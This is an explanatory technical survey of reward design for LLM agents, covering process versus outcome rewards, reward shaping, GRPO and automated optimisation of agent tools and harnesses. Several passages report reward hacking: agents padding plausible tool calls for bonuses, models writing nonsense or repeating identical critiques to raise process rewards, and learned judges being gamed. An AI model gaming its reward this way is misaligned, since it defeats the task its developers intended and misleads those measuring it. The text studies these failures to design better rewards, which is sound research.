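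Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision on the competition problems of the MATH dataset. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems. They collected 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues. The harder problems and the larger number of labels could both help explain why the two studies' results differ. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, notes that Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a verifier. A verifier can select the best of several finished solutions, which is different from rewarding a model for each step as it learns.

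### One reward for ten steps

Suppose the support agent takes ten steps to cancel an order. It verifies the customer, lists her orders and reads the policy, but at step 6 it picks the wrong order and never corrects the mistake. If the only reward is a zero at the end, it doesn't directly show that step 6 caused the failure and that the first five steps were fine. This is called the credit assignment problem. A grader that scored each step correctly could give the first five a positive reward and step 6 a negative one.

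Comparing several attempts at the same task recovers some of this information from final results alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, a score relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

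If two of eight attempts to cancel the order succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it. The sums below show roughly how strongly training encourages or discourages each action.

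| Action | Successful attempts with it | Failed attempts with it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies the customer | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Picks the right order | 2 | 1 | +2.9 |
| Picks the wrong order | 0 | 5 | −2.9 |

The algorithm leaves verification alone, because every attempt included it, and concentrates on the choice of order. Nobody had to label a step.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. In the example, one failed attempt picked the right order, and training discourages that choice in that attempt, although the two successes outweigh this. Training would also encourage a pointless lookup that happened to occur in both successful attempts. Such accidents are more likely in longer tasks.

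Researchers have refined the comparison without adding step labels. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a method called GiGPO groups steps that start from the same state before comparing them, and SPA-RL divides the final reward among the steps.

### When step rewards leave the goal unchanged

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of extra reward that is always safe. For an action a that takes the agent from state s to state s′, it has the form:

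F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, for example to express how close the agent is to finishing. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. If the extra reward has this form, the same policies (ways of choosing actions) are best with and without it. Any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

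The reason is easiest to follow when γ is 1. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(last state)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate values cancel. If every attempt starts in the same state and ends with a potential of zero, they all gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the danger of rewarding single steps with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. A designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward is now worth +2 and a move back −1, so the bicycle can earn points forever by going forward and back. If each move back also loses the 3 points that the move forward earned, the pair of moves loses 2 points and the incentive disappears. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in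 which a simulated rider with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point.

A bonus for every plausible tool call creates the same incentive. Suppose the support agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct cancellation and 0.2 for each plausible call, such as reading the order or the refund policy. A direct agent verifies the customer, finds the order, checks the policy and cancels. Another agent verifies the customer, rereads the order and the policy until it has made twelve calls, and stops without cancelling.

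| Behaviour | Final reward only | With 0.2 per plausible call | With potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels correctly, four calls | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Cancels nothing, twelve calls | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

The bonus makes the useless agent score higher. The best policy under this reward is to make as many lookups as the step limit allows and then cancel. In the last column, the potential is 0.2 for each condition met (customer verified, order found, policy checked) and returns to zero when the attempt ends. The agent therefore gains 0.2 when it first finds the order, gains nothing when it looks again, and finally loses the total it gained this way.

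Although the credit is later taken back, the agent receives it before the final reward, which helps algorithms that learn the value of individual states or actions. It makes no difference to an algorithm that uses only the total reward of each attempt, because the extra terms cancel. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, which is close to what an outcome reward model estimates.

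By the same theorem, shaping the reward with a potential leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is bad. If the final check looks only at the order's status, an agent that cancels without verifying the customer earns full marks, and no potential can change that. A designer who cares about verification has to change the goal, for example by subtracting 1 from the reward of any attempt that cancels without verifying the customer.

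Uesato and colleagues' general rule is that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. They also argue that process feedback is safer. An assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing from influencing their later judgments. But people must understand the actions well enough to judge them. For example, judging each decision in a chip layout takes an expert, while anybody can compare the power consumption of two finished layouts.

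### Bonuses for using tools

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that could crop and enlarge part of an image. One version added 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer if the model had also called the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool substantially more often, even on questions it could already answer without it. The bonus was fairly cautious because it applied only to correct answers, but it still gave a correct answer a higher reward with an unnecessary call than without one.

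*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, restricts its bonus further. A call counts only if it runs successfully, does more than read information, and doesn't repeat an earlier call with the same arguments. The twelve-call agent would earn almost nothing under these rules. But the shop's direct agent would also get no credit for looking up the order, which it has to do to cancel the right one.

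### Comparisons on agents that use tools

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) compares final and per-turn rewards in detail for customer service agents. The researchers trained two Qwen models on airline tasks from τ-bench and tested them on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, which they describe as separate from the training tasks. Each model attempted each test task four times.

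Their first set of turn rewards followed intuition. A call identical to one in the reference solution earned 1, a partial match at least 0.5, a lookup 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1. Errors and duplicate calls lost points. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave these results:

| Training | Updates to the model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| Final results, standard GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
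| Final results, turn-level version of GRPO | 60 | 68.0% |
| Intuitive turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | Not stated | 69.5% |

The intuitive rewards made the model worse than before training. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them gave the model no useful information. The two kinds of reward also conflicted, because the small bonus for a lookup could not offset the penalty for a failed attempt. Training therefore discouraged lookups that the agent needed.

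Modecrua and colleagues then set each reward according to how well that kind of call distinguished successes from failures. They now gave lookups no reward and subtracted 0.1 for a change that matched no reference call. They also altered how the algorithm combined turn rewards with the final result. The pass rate rose to 69.5%, only three more successes in 200 trials than the best run trained on final results alone.

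The 14-point gap between 68% and 54% also overstates the harm done by the intuitive rewards. The researchers estimate that 70% of the gap came from the outcome-only run's higher learning rate, which made each update change the model more. That leaves about four points for the rewards themselves. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar pattern, scoring 63.8% before training, 64.6% with outcome-only training, 57.3% with intuitive turn rewards and 66.7% after calibration. But its outcome-only score comes from update 60, and performance fell significantly after update 70.

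Calibration against final results can also fail to reward a required step. If an airline's final check doesn't detect that the agent skipped identity verification, verification may be equally common in successes and failures, and the method would set its reward to zero. The method also needs reference solutions, which τ-bench supplies but a shop would have to write itself.

Process rewards did much better in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trained Qwen-3.5-9B on software repairs and command-line work. When training used final results alone, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified improved for 15 updates, then fell roughly to its starting level by update 20. With added process rewards that a program could verify, the score improved throughout all 30 updates. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, training on final results alone improved the score slowly and unevenly over 80 updates, while training with process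 rewards stayed consistently ahead. The paper hypothesises that rewards for final results sometimes reinforce bad intermediate steps, which destabilises training later.

An experiment with data-analysis agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) had a similar result. A model trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on the benchmark DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, higher than a model trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only model's answers became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after 200 updates. Process rewards also raised pass@3, while outcome-only training did not. Step feedback may therefore have kept the model trying different approaches instead of settling early on one.

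In both studies, the outcome-only run stalled or collapsed. Better settings might have prevented this, since Modecrua and colleagues' two outcome-only runs with their larger model ended 14 points apart. A single badly tuned baseline can thus produce a difference as large as the one researchers attribute to step rewards. *RLVP* (2026) similarly warns that gains from turn rewards depend heavily on the training algorithm.

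Other results are also mixed. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) trained an agent that searches once and then answers. With rewards for each turn, all its search calls ran successfully and it gave more correct answers than with GRPO on final results. But the task has only two turns, so there is little credit to assign. Modecrua and colleagues cite WebAgent-R1, a 2025 web navigation project, as evidence for final rewards, which worked better there than rewards for intermediate steps.

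A common design simply adds the two kinds of reward. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a process reward model judges each step m times, using what happened next as evidence, and the reward for the step is:

reward = final result + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Here each r is one of the m judgments. The paper cites earlier work in which training on this sum consistently beat training on final results alone for agents that operate screens, play text games or write code. But the step scores are not differences in a potential, so the theorem does not protect against a judge that keeps approving plausible but useless steps.

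### DeepSeek's objections and later developments

DeepSeek decided in 2025 not to train its reasoning model with process rewards, which score individual steps. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned from rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so a model can learn long chains of reasoning without process rewards.

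*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for avoiding process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model under training will learn to exploit a learned reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, so the last objection applies to learned reward models in general, not only to those that score steps.

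Steps are easier to define for agents that use tools. Each message or tool call is a natural unit, so annotators don't have to divide a long passage of reasoning into steps. The result of each step also usually gives some evidence of whether it worked. However, one message can still contain both a correct lookup and a misreading of the result.

Labeling steps also takes less work than it used to. According to *LeanPRM*, a method called Math-Shepherd has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This is harder with a support agent, because every continuation needs a copy of the shop's database as it stood at that step.

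Another approach trains judges only on whether their final verdicts are right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such judges also became better at locating the first error, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had learned to recognise bad steps. On AgentProcessBench, first-error accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, and the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. To verify a mathematical answer, a judge usually has to check each step of the derivation, but an agent can fail by omitting something, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

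Reward hacking remains a problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained with process reward models learned to write nonsense or add unnecessary steps. Capping the step rewards and basing them on differences between scores reduced the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process rewards when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training it began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

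Some newer systems therefore use code to check a few narrow requirements and judge everything else by the final result. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool call in the wrong format ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1, and attempts that end normally are scored on the task. Making extra calls can't increase an agent's reward under this rule. *RLVP* also prefers checks that code can verify and cautions against learned judges because models can game them. But a badly chosen reward is still unsafe when code checks it, since a program could recognise every plausible lookup correctly and still reward the twelve-call agent too much.

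DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers. This agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result and with AgentProcessBench, where step labels helped judges pick the best of several attempts. When a judge only selects among attempts, the model that produced them doesn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a team can use the scores for selection before using them for training.

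Most research on training agents still measures only whether they complete the task, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* points out. This measure would miss a difference in the reasoning behind correct answers, like the one Uesato and colleagues found.

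## Repairing tools from the records of failed runs

Developers who can't retrain a model can still improve the tools it calls. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide from September 2025, describes a workflow for this. A developer builds a prototype of a tool, tries it by hand, and writes realistic tasks with answers that a grader can check. The developer then uses a simple loop to run an agent on every task, reads the traces, has a coding agent revise the tools, and tests the revised tools on held-out tasks.

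Many tools need repair because they were designed for ordinary programs. A program can easily go through a whole address book one entry at a time, but an agent has to take in every entry as text, which uses up its limited context window. Anthropic therefore suggests giving agents a search_contacts tool instead of list_contacts.

### Tasks that can expose a faulty tool

In one of Anthropic's examples of a strong task, customer 9182 reports being charged three times for a single purchase attempt. The agent must find the relevant log entries and work out whether other customers had the same problem. The weak version of the task tells the agent to search the payment logs for purchase_complete and that customer's number.

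The weak task names the log, the event and the filter, so an agent can pass by copying them into a search tool, even if the tool is badly described. For the strong task, the agent has to choose its tools, decide what to search for and interpret the results. This may take dozens of calls, which can expose a fault in any of the tools.

Checking only an agent's final answers can miss faults in its tools. In Anthropic's *Tool evaluation* (2025), a runnable example for developers, an agent correctly solved all eight maths problems it was given, using a calculator tool that had no description. But by its own summaries, 14 of its 22 calls failed, because the tool lacked functions such as square roots and rounding. To calculate a pH value, the agent tried and failed six times to reach a logarithm function and once to use a sum, then wrote out a series term by term.

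This tool gets full marks in an outcome-based evaluation, but a developer learns from the trace that the description should list the supported functions, or that the tool should offer more of them. The agent in this example also had to write feedback on the tool after each task, and it proposed both repairs. Anthropic warns that what agents leave out of such feedback is often more important than what they include, so developers should also read the tool calls.

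### From a symptom to a repair

When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to queries that didn't need it, which biased the results. This looks like a fault in the model's judgment, but the team corrected it by improving the tool's description. The guide links several other symptoms to repairs:

| Symptom in the traces | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| The agent makes many redundant calls to get through a long list | Change the page size or the limit on the length of a result |
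| It passes invalid parameters | Clarify the description, add an example, or rename "user" to "user_id" |
| It adds a needless "2025" to searches | Reword the search tool's description |
| It makes the same chain of lookups in task after task | Combine them in one tool |
| It confuses the search tools of two services | Put the service's name in each tool's name |
| It gets long identifiers wrong | Return readable names or short numbers |
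| It guesses at alternatives after an error | State in the error message what the tool accepts |

A symptom can have several causes, so these repairs are only first guesses. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* narrows down the causes by comparing successful and failed traces. The comparison can show whether the description lacked information, the arguments were unclear, or the tool had an undocumented constraint.

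Some repairs conflict, such as shortening a tool's results and adding information the agent needs. In Anthropic's example of a tool for the messaging service Slack, a detailed result takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. The concise version omits the identifiers that the agent needs for later calls, such as fetching the replies to a message. Anthropic's solution is a parameter that lets the agent choose between the two versions.

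Anthropic reports that this process improved even on tools its researchers had written by hand, as measured on held-out tasks. In an earlier experiment, which Willison quotes on his weblog, an agent tried a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Both results come from Anthropic's own accounts of its internal work.

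### An optimiser for shared tools

The owner of a tool often has no control over the agents that call it, but any improvement to the tool reaches all of them. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) automated Anthropic's workflow for this situation at Netflix. Its optimiser is Pi, a small open-source coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments. AT-AT changes only the tools, whereas Meta-Harness can rewrite an agent's whole harness.

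The optimiser reads the tools' source code and traces from a set of training tasks, each marked with its final result. Its first message contains the first 4,000 characters of every failed trace and of up to three successful ones, and it can search the full traces in files. It is instructed to look for problems caused by the tools rather than by the agent's judgment, including wrong choices caused by unclear descriptions, results the agent couldn't act on, and workarounds for something a tool should do in one step.

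It may edit the tools' descriptions and, if the owner permits, their code. It may also add a tool. It must keep existing names and parameters, because agents already depend on them, and it must not write task identifiers, specific inputs or expected answers into the tools.

A validation step then checks that the edited files are valid code and that the optimiser has not changed any other file. If the check fails, the optimiser can try again, up to five attempts in total. The check would catch a missing bracket, but neither it nor the optimiser can detect that an edit has made the agent worse, because AT-AT never runs the agent with the new tools. Rehan's PromptSmith, by comparison, reran its tests after every edit. AT-AT's single pass cost between $2 and $11 for each group of tools.

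### How a tool's result changes the next step

An agent reads a tool's description before calling it, and the result or error message is then added to the text from which the model produces its next step. Ravichandran and colleagues use the term "feedback shaping" for improving this information. Small changes to it could matter a great deal, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an unchanged agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences grow into different strategies.

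One of the edited tools, get_data_usage, belongs to the telephone company support agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025) and reports how much data a line has used. In a trace from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the tool returned 8.7 GB used, a limit of 15 GB, no extra data bought, and the end date of the billing cycle. AT-AT's version also returns the remaining allowance and whether the customer has exceeded the limit. For this line, it would report that 6.3 GB remains and that the limit has not been exceeded. The agent no longer has to recognise that it should subtract one figure from the other, or do the subtraction itself.

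It isn't clear that this edit helped much. Ravichandran and colleagues examined a task in which the customer had used 15.1 GB of a 15 GB allowance. Agents that checked the right line recognised the problem even without the new fields, but the customer had three lines, and some agents checked only the first. AT-AT had added a tool, get_line_by_phone, that finds the line from the customer's phone number. An agent with this tool dealt with the right line in all five trials, while an agent with only edited descriptions stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30. Five trials are too few to be sure that the tool prevents the mistake, since an agent with an error rate of 7 in 30 would still get all five right about 26% of the time.

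An airline task is a better example of feedback shaping. A customer demanded a refund for a flight he claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, within the policy's 24-hour limit. The original tool returned the booking date, and the policy included the current time, so the agent could have checked the claim. Instead, it accepted the claim and cancelled the flight. AT-AT's version of the tool also returned the time since booking, about 321 hours, and a field showing that the booking was not within 24 hours. Given this result, the agent refused.

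### Thirty trials and a permutation test

Edits to tools need repeated trials as much as edits to prompts do. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 after three new runs of each.

Ravichandran and colleagues therefore ran each held-out task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the revised ones. They compared the results with a paired permutation test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the shop revises its tools and gets these results:

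| Task | Successes with original tools | Successes with revised tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel two orders | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 | +6 |
| Refund a late parcel | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 | +5 |
| Change an address | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 | +4 |
| Cancel one order | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 | +3 |
| Refuse a stranger | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 | −2 |
| Total | 99 of 150 | 115 of 150 | +16 |

If the revision had no effect, the two results for each task could just as well have been the other way round. With five tasks, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the pairs. The total is at least +16 in only two of them: the observed arrangement, and the one that turns the −2 into +2 for a total of +20. Two more arrangements give −16 and −20. So the p-value, the probability of a difference this large in either direction, is:

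p = 4 / 32 = 12.5%

A gain of almost 11 points is thus not significant at the usual 5% level. More trials of the same five tasks could not make it significant, because even if all five improved, two of the 32 arrangements would be at least as extreme, for a p-value of 6.25%. The shop needs at least six tasks to get a significant result.

With 40 tasks there are about a trillion arrangements, so Ravichandran and colleagues estimated the p-value from a random sample of them. They could have calculated it exactly with the algorithm in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022), which handles 10,000 pairs in about a tenth of a second when the statistic is a sum of whole numbers, such as a count of successes.

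### Gains in Telecom, none in Retail

The main experiments used τ²-bench-verified, a corrected version of the customer service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The percentages below are based on 20 held-out tasks in Airline and 40 each in Retail and Telecom. DRAFT and ToolObserver are earlier methods that rewrite tool documentation, and GEPA is a prompt optimiser, used here to optimise the toolset as if it were a prompt.

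| Tools | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Cost per Telecom trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.17% | 77.00% | 29.50% | 10.0 cents |
| AT-AT | 59.17% | 74.67% | 36.75% | 9.9 cents |
| AT-AT, descriptions only | 51.33% | 74.08% | 31.17% | 28.6 cents |
| AT-AT, no past traces | 50.33% | 75.42% | 30.42% | 28.5 cents |
| One model request instead of a coding agent | 52.50% | 74.92% | 30.50% | 11.5 cents |
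| DRAFT | 53.50% | 75.50% | 25.58% | 12.6 cents |
| ToolObserver | 55.83% | 75.92% | 31.67% | 12.8 cents |
| GEPA | 51.50% | 76.08% | 29.25% | 11.3 cents |

AT-AT's gain of 7.25 points in Telecom (p = 0.0033) is the only significant improvement in the table. Its 7-point gain in Airline is not significant (p = 0.23). Airline has half as many tasks, and the gain was probably concentrated in a few of them. DRAFT made the Telecom agent significantly worse, by 3.9 points (p = 0.0026).

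The table contains 21 comparisons with the original tools, so about one would be significant by chance even if no edit had any effect. Neither Telecom result would remain significant after a strict correction for all 21. Repeating the work with other models as the optimiser provides better evidence. AT-AT raised the Telecom pass rate to 47.58% with GPT-5.6 Sol and to 38.42% with Kimi K3. Both gains were significant, but neither model produced a significant gain in Airline.

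In Retail, every optimised toolset scored below the original, but none significantly. GEPA's toolset was byte-for-byte identical to the original and still scored 0.92 points lower, so the run with the original tools may have been lucky.

Ravichandran and colleagues also argue that Retail had less to gain from tool repairs. They had a language model examine 24 failed trials from each domain. It judged that changes to the tools' code could have fixed failures in an estimated 3.1% of all Retail trials and 8.9% of all Telecom trials. Most Retail failures were reasoning errors that occurred after the tools had returned the necessary information.

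These estimates are rough. At the pass rates in the table, both correspond to about three of the 24 failures, so the difference comes mainly from the larger number of failures in Telecom. The 18-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol is twice the maximum gain implied by the Telecom estimate. Either the language model missed faults in the tools, or better tools also prevented errors that it had attributed to the agent.

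The identical toolset also casts doubt on the cost figures. In Retail, trials with it cost 13% more than trials with the original tools, a highly significant difference in the permutation test. In Telecom, the version of AT-AT limited to descriptions changed only four descriptions, yet the cost per trial nearly tripled. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that longer tool files and varying discounts for cached text affected the costs. Longer files can't explain the higher cost of the identical toolset, so AT-AT's apparent savings over rival methods may have little to do with its edits.

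Ravichandran and colleagues evaluated one toolset from each optimiser, and they acknowledge this limit. Thirty trials per task measure how well that toolset works, but not how much the tools would differ if the optimiser ran again. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven optimisation methods at least eight times each on several benchmarks. Between runs of the same method, the true quality of the result varied with a standard deviation of up to 12.3 points. The comparison may also favour AT-AT because Ravichandran and colleagues restricted the rival methods to a single pass, although DRAFT and ToolObserver normally explore the tools over several rounds.

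AT-AT is mainly meant to help many different agents, but the evidence that it does is still weak. In a separate experiment, the optimiser read traces from five models, and the researchers tested its new tools with the same five. The average pass rate rose by 1.7 points in Airline and 2.6 in Retail and fell by 0.8 in Telecom, but none of these changes was significant.

### What the optimiser could see and change

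Two of the ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method, help explain the Telecom gain. Without past traces, the optimiser could edit the code but had no record of where the agent had gone wrong, and the pass rate rose by less than one point. When the optimiser had traces but could edit only descriptions, the pass rate rose by less than two points. Traces therefore seem to help when they point to something the optimiser can change. Agents that looked up the wrong line needed a tool that found the right one, and an optimiser limited to descriptions couldn't add it. Traces of faulty reasoning in Retail likewise showed the optimiser little that it could change.

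The ablations don't prove that access to the code is essential. The version limited to descriptions also lacked the trace excerpts in its first message, though it could open the full files. ToolObserver, which edits only documentation, raised the Telecom score significantly when it ran on other models, to 40.50% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.67% with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 result is less than a point below AT-AT's with the same model. So some failures that seem to need new code may be fixable with a better description.

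The amount of trace the optimiser could read may also matter. The Telecom pass rate was 26.92%, below the original, when the optimiser saw only the excerpts and was not instructed to make general edits. The researchers made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Coding tools and production servers

Ravichandran and colleagues also applied AT-AT to the tools in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, pass@1 rose from 49.32% to 51.36%, pass@3 from 59.43% to 61.34%, and pass@10 from 68.18% to 70.45%. On TBLite, a lighter substitute for that benchmark, pass@1 rose from 75.60% to 77.20% and pass@3 from 88.65% to 89.63%, while pass@10 stayed at 94%.

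These gains are too small to be convincing. The increase in pass@10 on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to one task, and the researchers report no significance test. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a 3.4-point difference between two methods on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 independent runs of each method, and that confirming a 1.2-point difference takes 181. By the same formula, a two-point difference would take more than 60 runs of each.

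Although AT-AT was allowed to edit OpenCode's code, it changed only descriptions. Some of the edits documented limits that the agent would otherwise have had to discover. The search tool's description now includes its limit of 100 matches, and the file reader's description includes a limit of about 50 KB. A more doubtful edit removed a warning that the tool for writing files fails if the agent hasn't first read the existing file. The code stayed the same, so if the warning was accurate, the agent now has to learn this from an error.

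The last experiment used three production servers at Netflix that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The first searches internal documentation, the second searches and summarises workplace chat, and the third gives engineering guidance. The tasks were real requests from the previous two weeks, and AT-AT edited only descriptions.

| Server (held-out results, before → after) | Tasks passed | Tool calls | Failed tool calls | Content score | Cost per session |
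|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation search | 8 → 8 of 10 | 176 → 133 | 15 → 10 | 88.3% → 80.0% | $0.96 → $0.74 |
| Workplace chat | 0 → 0 of 5 | 121 → 86 | 73 → 37 | 37.7% → 36.7% | $0.44 → $0.28 |
| Engineering guidance | 6 → 8 of 11 | 114 → 76 | 0 → 0 | 64.7% → 69.0% | $0.29 → $0.24 |

The agents made fewer calls and cost less on all three servers. At these rates, the savings would cover the optimiser's cost after about six sessions on the documentation server, 42 on the chat server and 145 on the engineering server. But each task ran only once before and once after the edits. The gain of two passed tasks on the engineering server is weak evidence of improvement, since a permutation test would give a p-value of at least 50%. On the documentation server, an LLM judge also rated the content of the answers lower after the edits, so some of the calls saved may have been useful.

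The chat server's results also show a risk of giving credit for steps. An agent that failed a task could still earn up to half a point for tool calls that ran without error. The average score rose from 22.3% to 35.1%, although the agent completed none of the five tasks with either version.

After the edits, 37 of the 86 calls to the chat server still failed. One new description includes an instruction to distinguish a channel the agent isn't allowed to open from a search with no results. If the remaining errors come from missing permissions, rewording the descriptions won't remove them, and the traces will be useful only to someone who can grant access.

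## How much detail an automatic developer needs

AT-AT read old traces once and edited only the tools. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's whole harness, with access to the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. The paper also varied what the coding agent could read, so it is the main evidence on how detailed feedback has to be.

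### Rewriting a harness from its history

Lee and colleagues search for the harness with the highest expected reward:

H* = the harness H that maximises E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the trace of one trial at that task with harness H, and r is the reward the grader gives the trial. E is the average over tasks and random variation between trials. The agent's model stays the same throughout. For the shop's support agent, r could be 1 if the outcome check on the order database passes, and 0 otherwise.

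The search runs in a loop:

1. A program runs a few existing harnesses on a search set of tasks and saves each one's source code, scores and traces in its own folder.
2. A coding agent, called the proposer, looks through these folders with ordinary search commands and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. The program checks that each new harness has the required interface, runs it on the search set and saves the results in a new folder.
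4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program runs the best harnesses on test data that the proposer has never seen.

If there are two goals, such as high accuracy and short prompts, the program keeps every harness that no other harness beats on both. This group is called the Pareto frontier.

The proposer was Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The proposer could choose which earlier version to build on, whereas TDAD's PromptSmith always edited its current prompt. In the most demanding search, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, of which about 41% were source code and 40% were traces.

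The reward in these experiments depends on the result, such as a correct label or a solved task, so making the agent's steps look tidier does not raise a harness's score. But the proposer uses a record of those steps to work out how to raise the score.

### Scores, summaries and traces

Lee and colleagues used a classification task to find out which information matters. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new cases. The harness controls which examples are stored and which are shown to the model. The three datasets cover criminal charges, diseases and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule.

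The proposer could always read the source code of earlier harnesses and their scores. In one condition it had nothing else, in another it also had summaries written by a language model, and in the full version it had the traces.

| Proposer's information | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses better than asking without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
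| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With full traces, even the median harness beat the best one from either of the other conditions. Adding summaries to the scores barely raised the median, and the best harness was slightly worse. In this experiment, scores and summaries were no more useful than repeated attempts without feedback, in which the same coding agent wrote each harness independently from the starting version. Those attempts had a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%.

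An accurate summary can still omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the support agent keeps refusing to cancel orders for genuine customers. If the summary includes only the fact that verification failed, a developer might loosen the verification rule, which would be dangerous. The trace also contains the error from verify_identity, which rejected the postcode because it had a space in it. The right fix is to make the tool accept spaces. Whoever writes the summary has to choose what to keep before anyone has diagnosed the fault, so they are likely to leave out a detail as trivial as a space.

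Something similar may explain the result in classification. The developer can't tell from a low score on criminal charges which charges the model confuses, but it can find out from the traces. The most accurate harness lists all possible labels, gives one relevant example of each, and then puts very similar cases with different labels side by side. Its test accuracy on criminal charges was 45%, compared with 29% for ACE, the best harness designed by people. On the chemistry dataset, it was two points worse than ACE.

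These results are tentative for several reasons. The accuracies in the table come from the search set, and the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on the test data. They report one search per condition, and Zeng and colleagues found that repeated runs of one optimisation method can differ widely. They also used only one way of summarising, and a better one might have kept the useful details. Most importantly, the results come from a single classification setting, in which the model labels a case in one or two calls. The support agent acts over many steps, so its traces contain more possible causes of a failure and much more irrelevant text.

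### Diagnosing an edit that made things worse

The log of a search on Terminal-Bench 2 gives an example with a real agent. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug in the control loop and added an instruction for the agent to clean up after itself. The pass rate fell from 64.4% for the starting harness to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer compared the two versions and attributed the drop to the shared cleanup instruction, which had led the agent to delete things it still needed. It then tried the bug fixes with the original prompt, and the rate rose to 63.3%.

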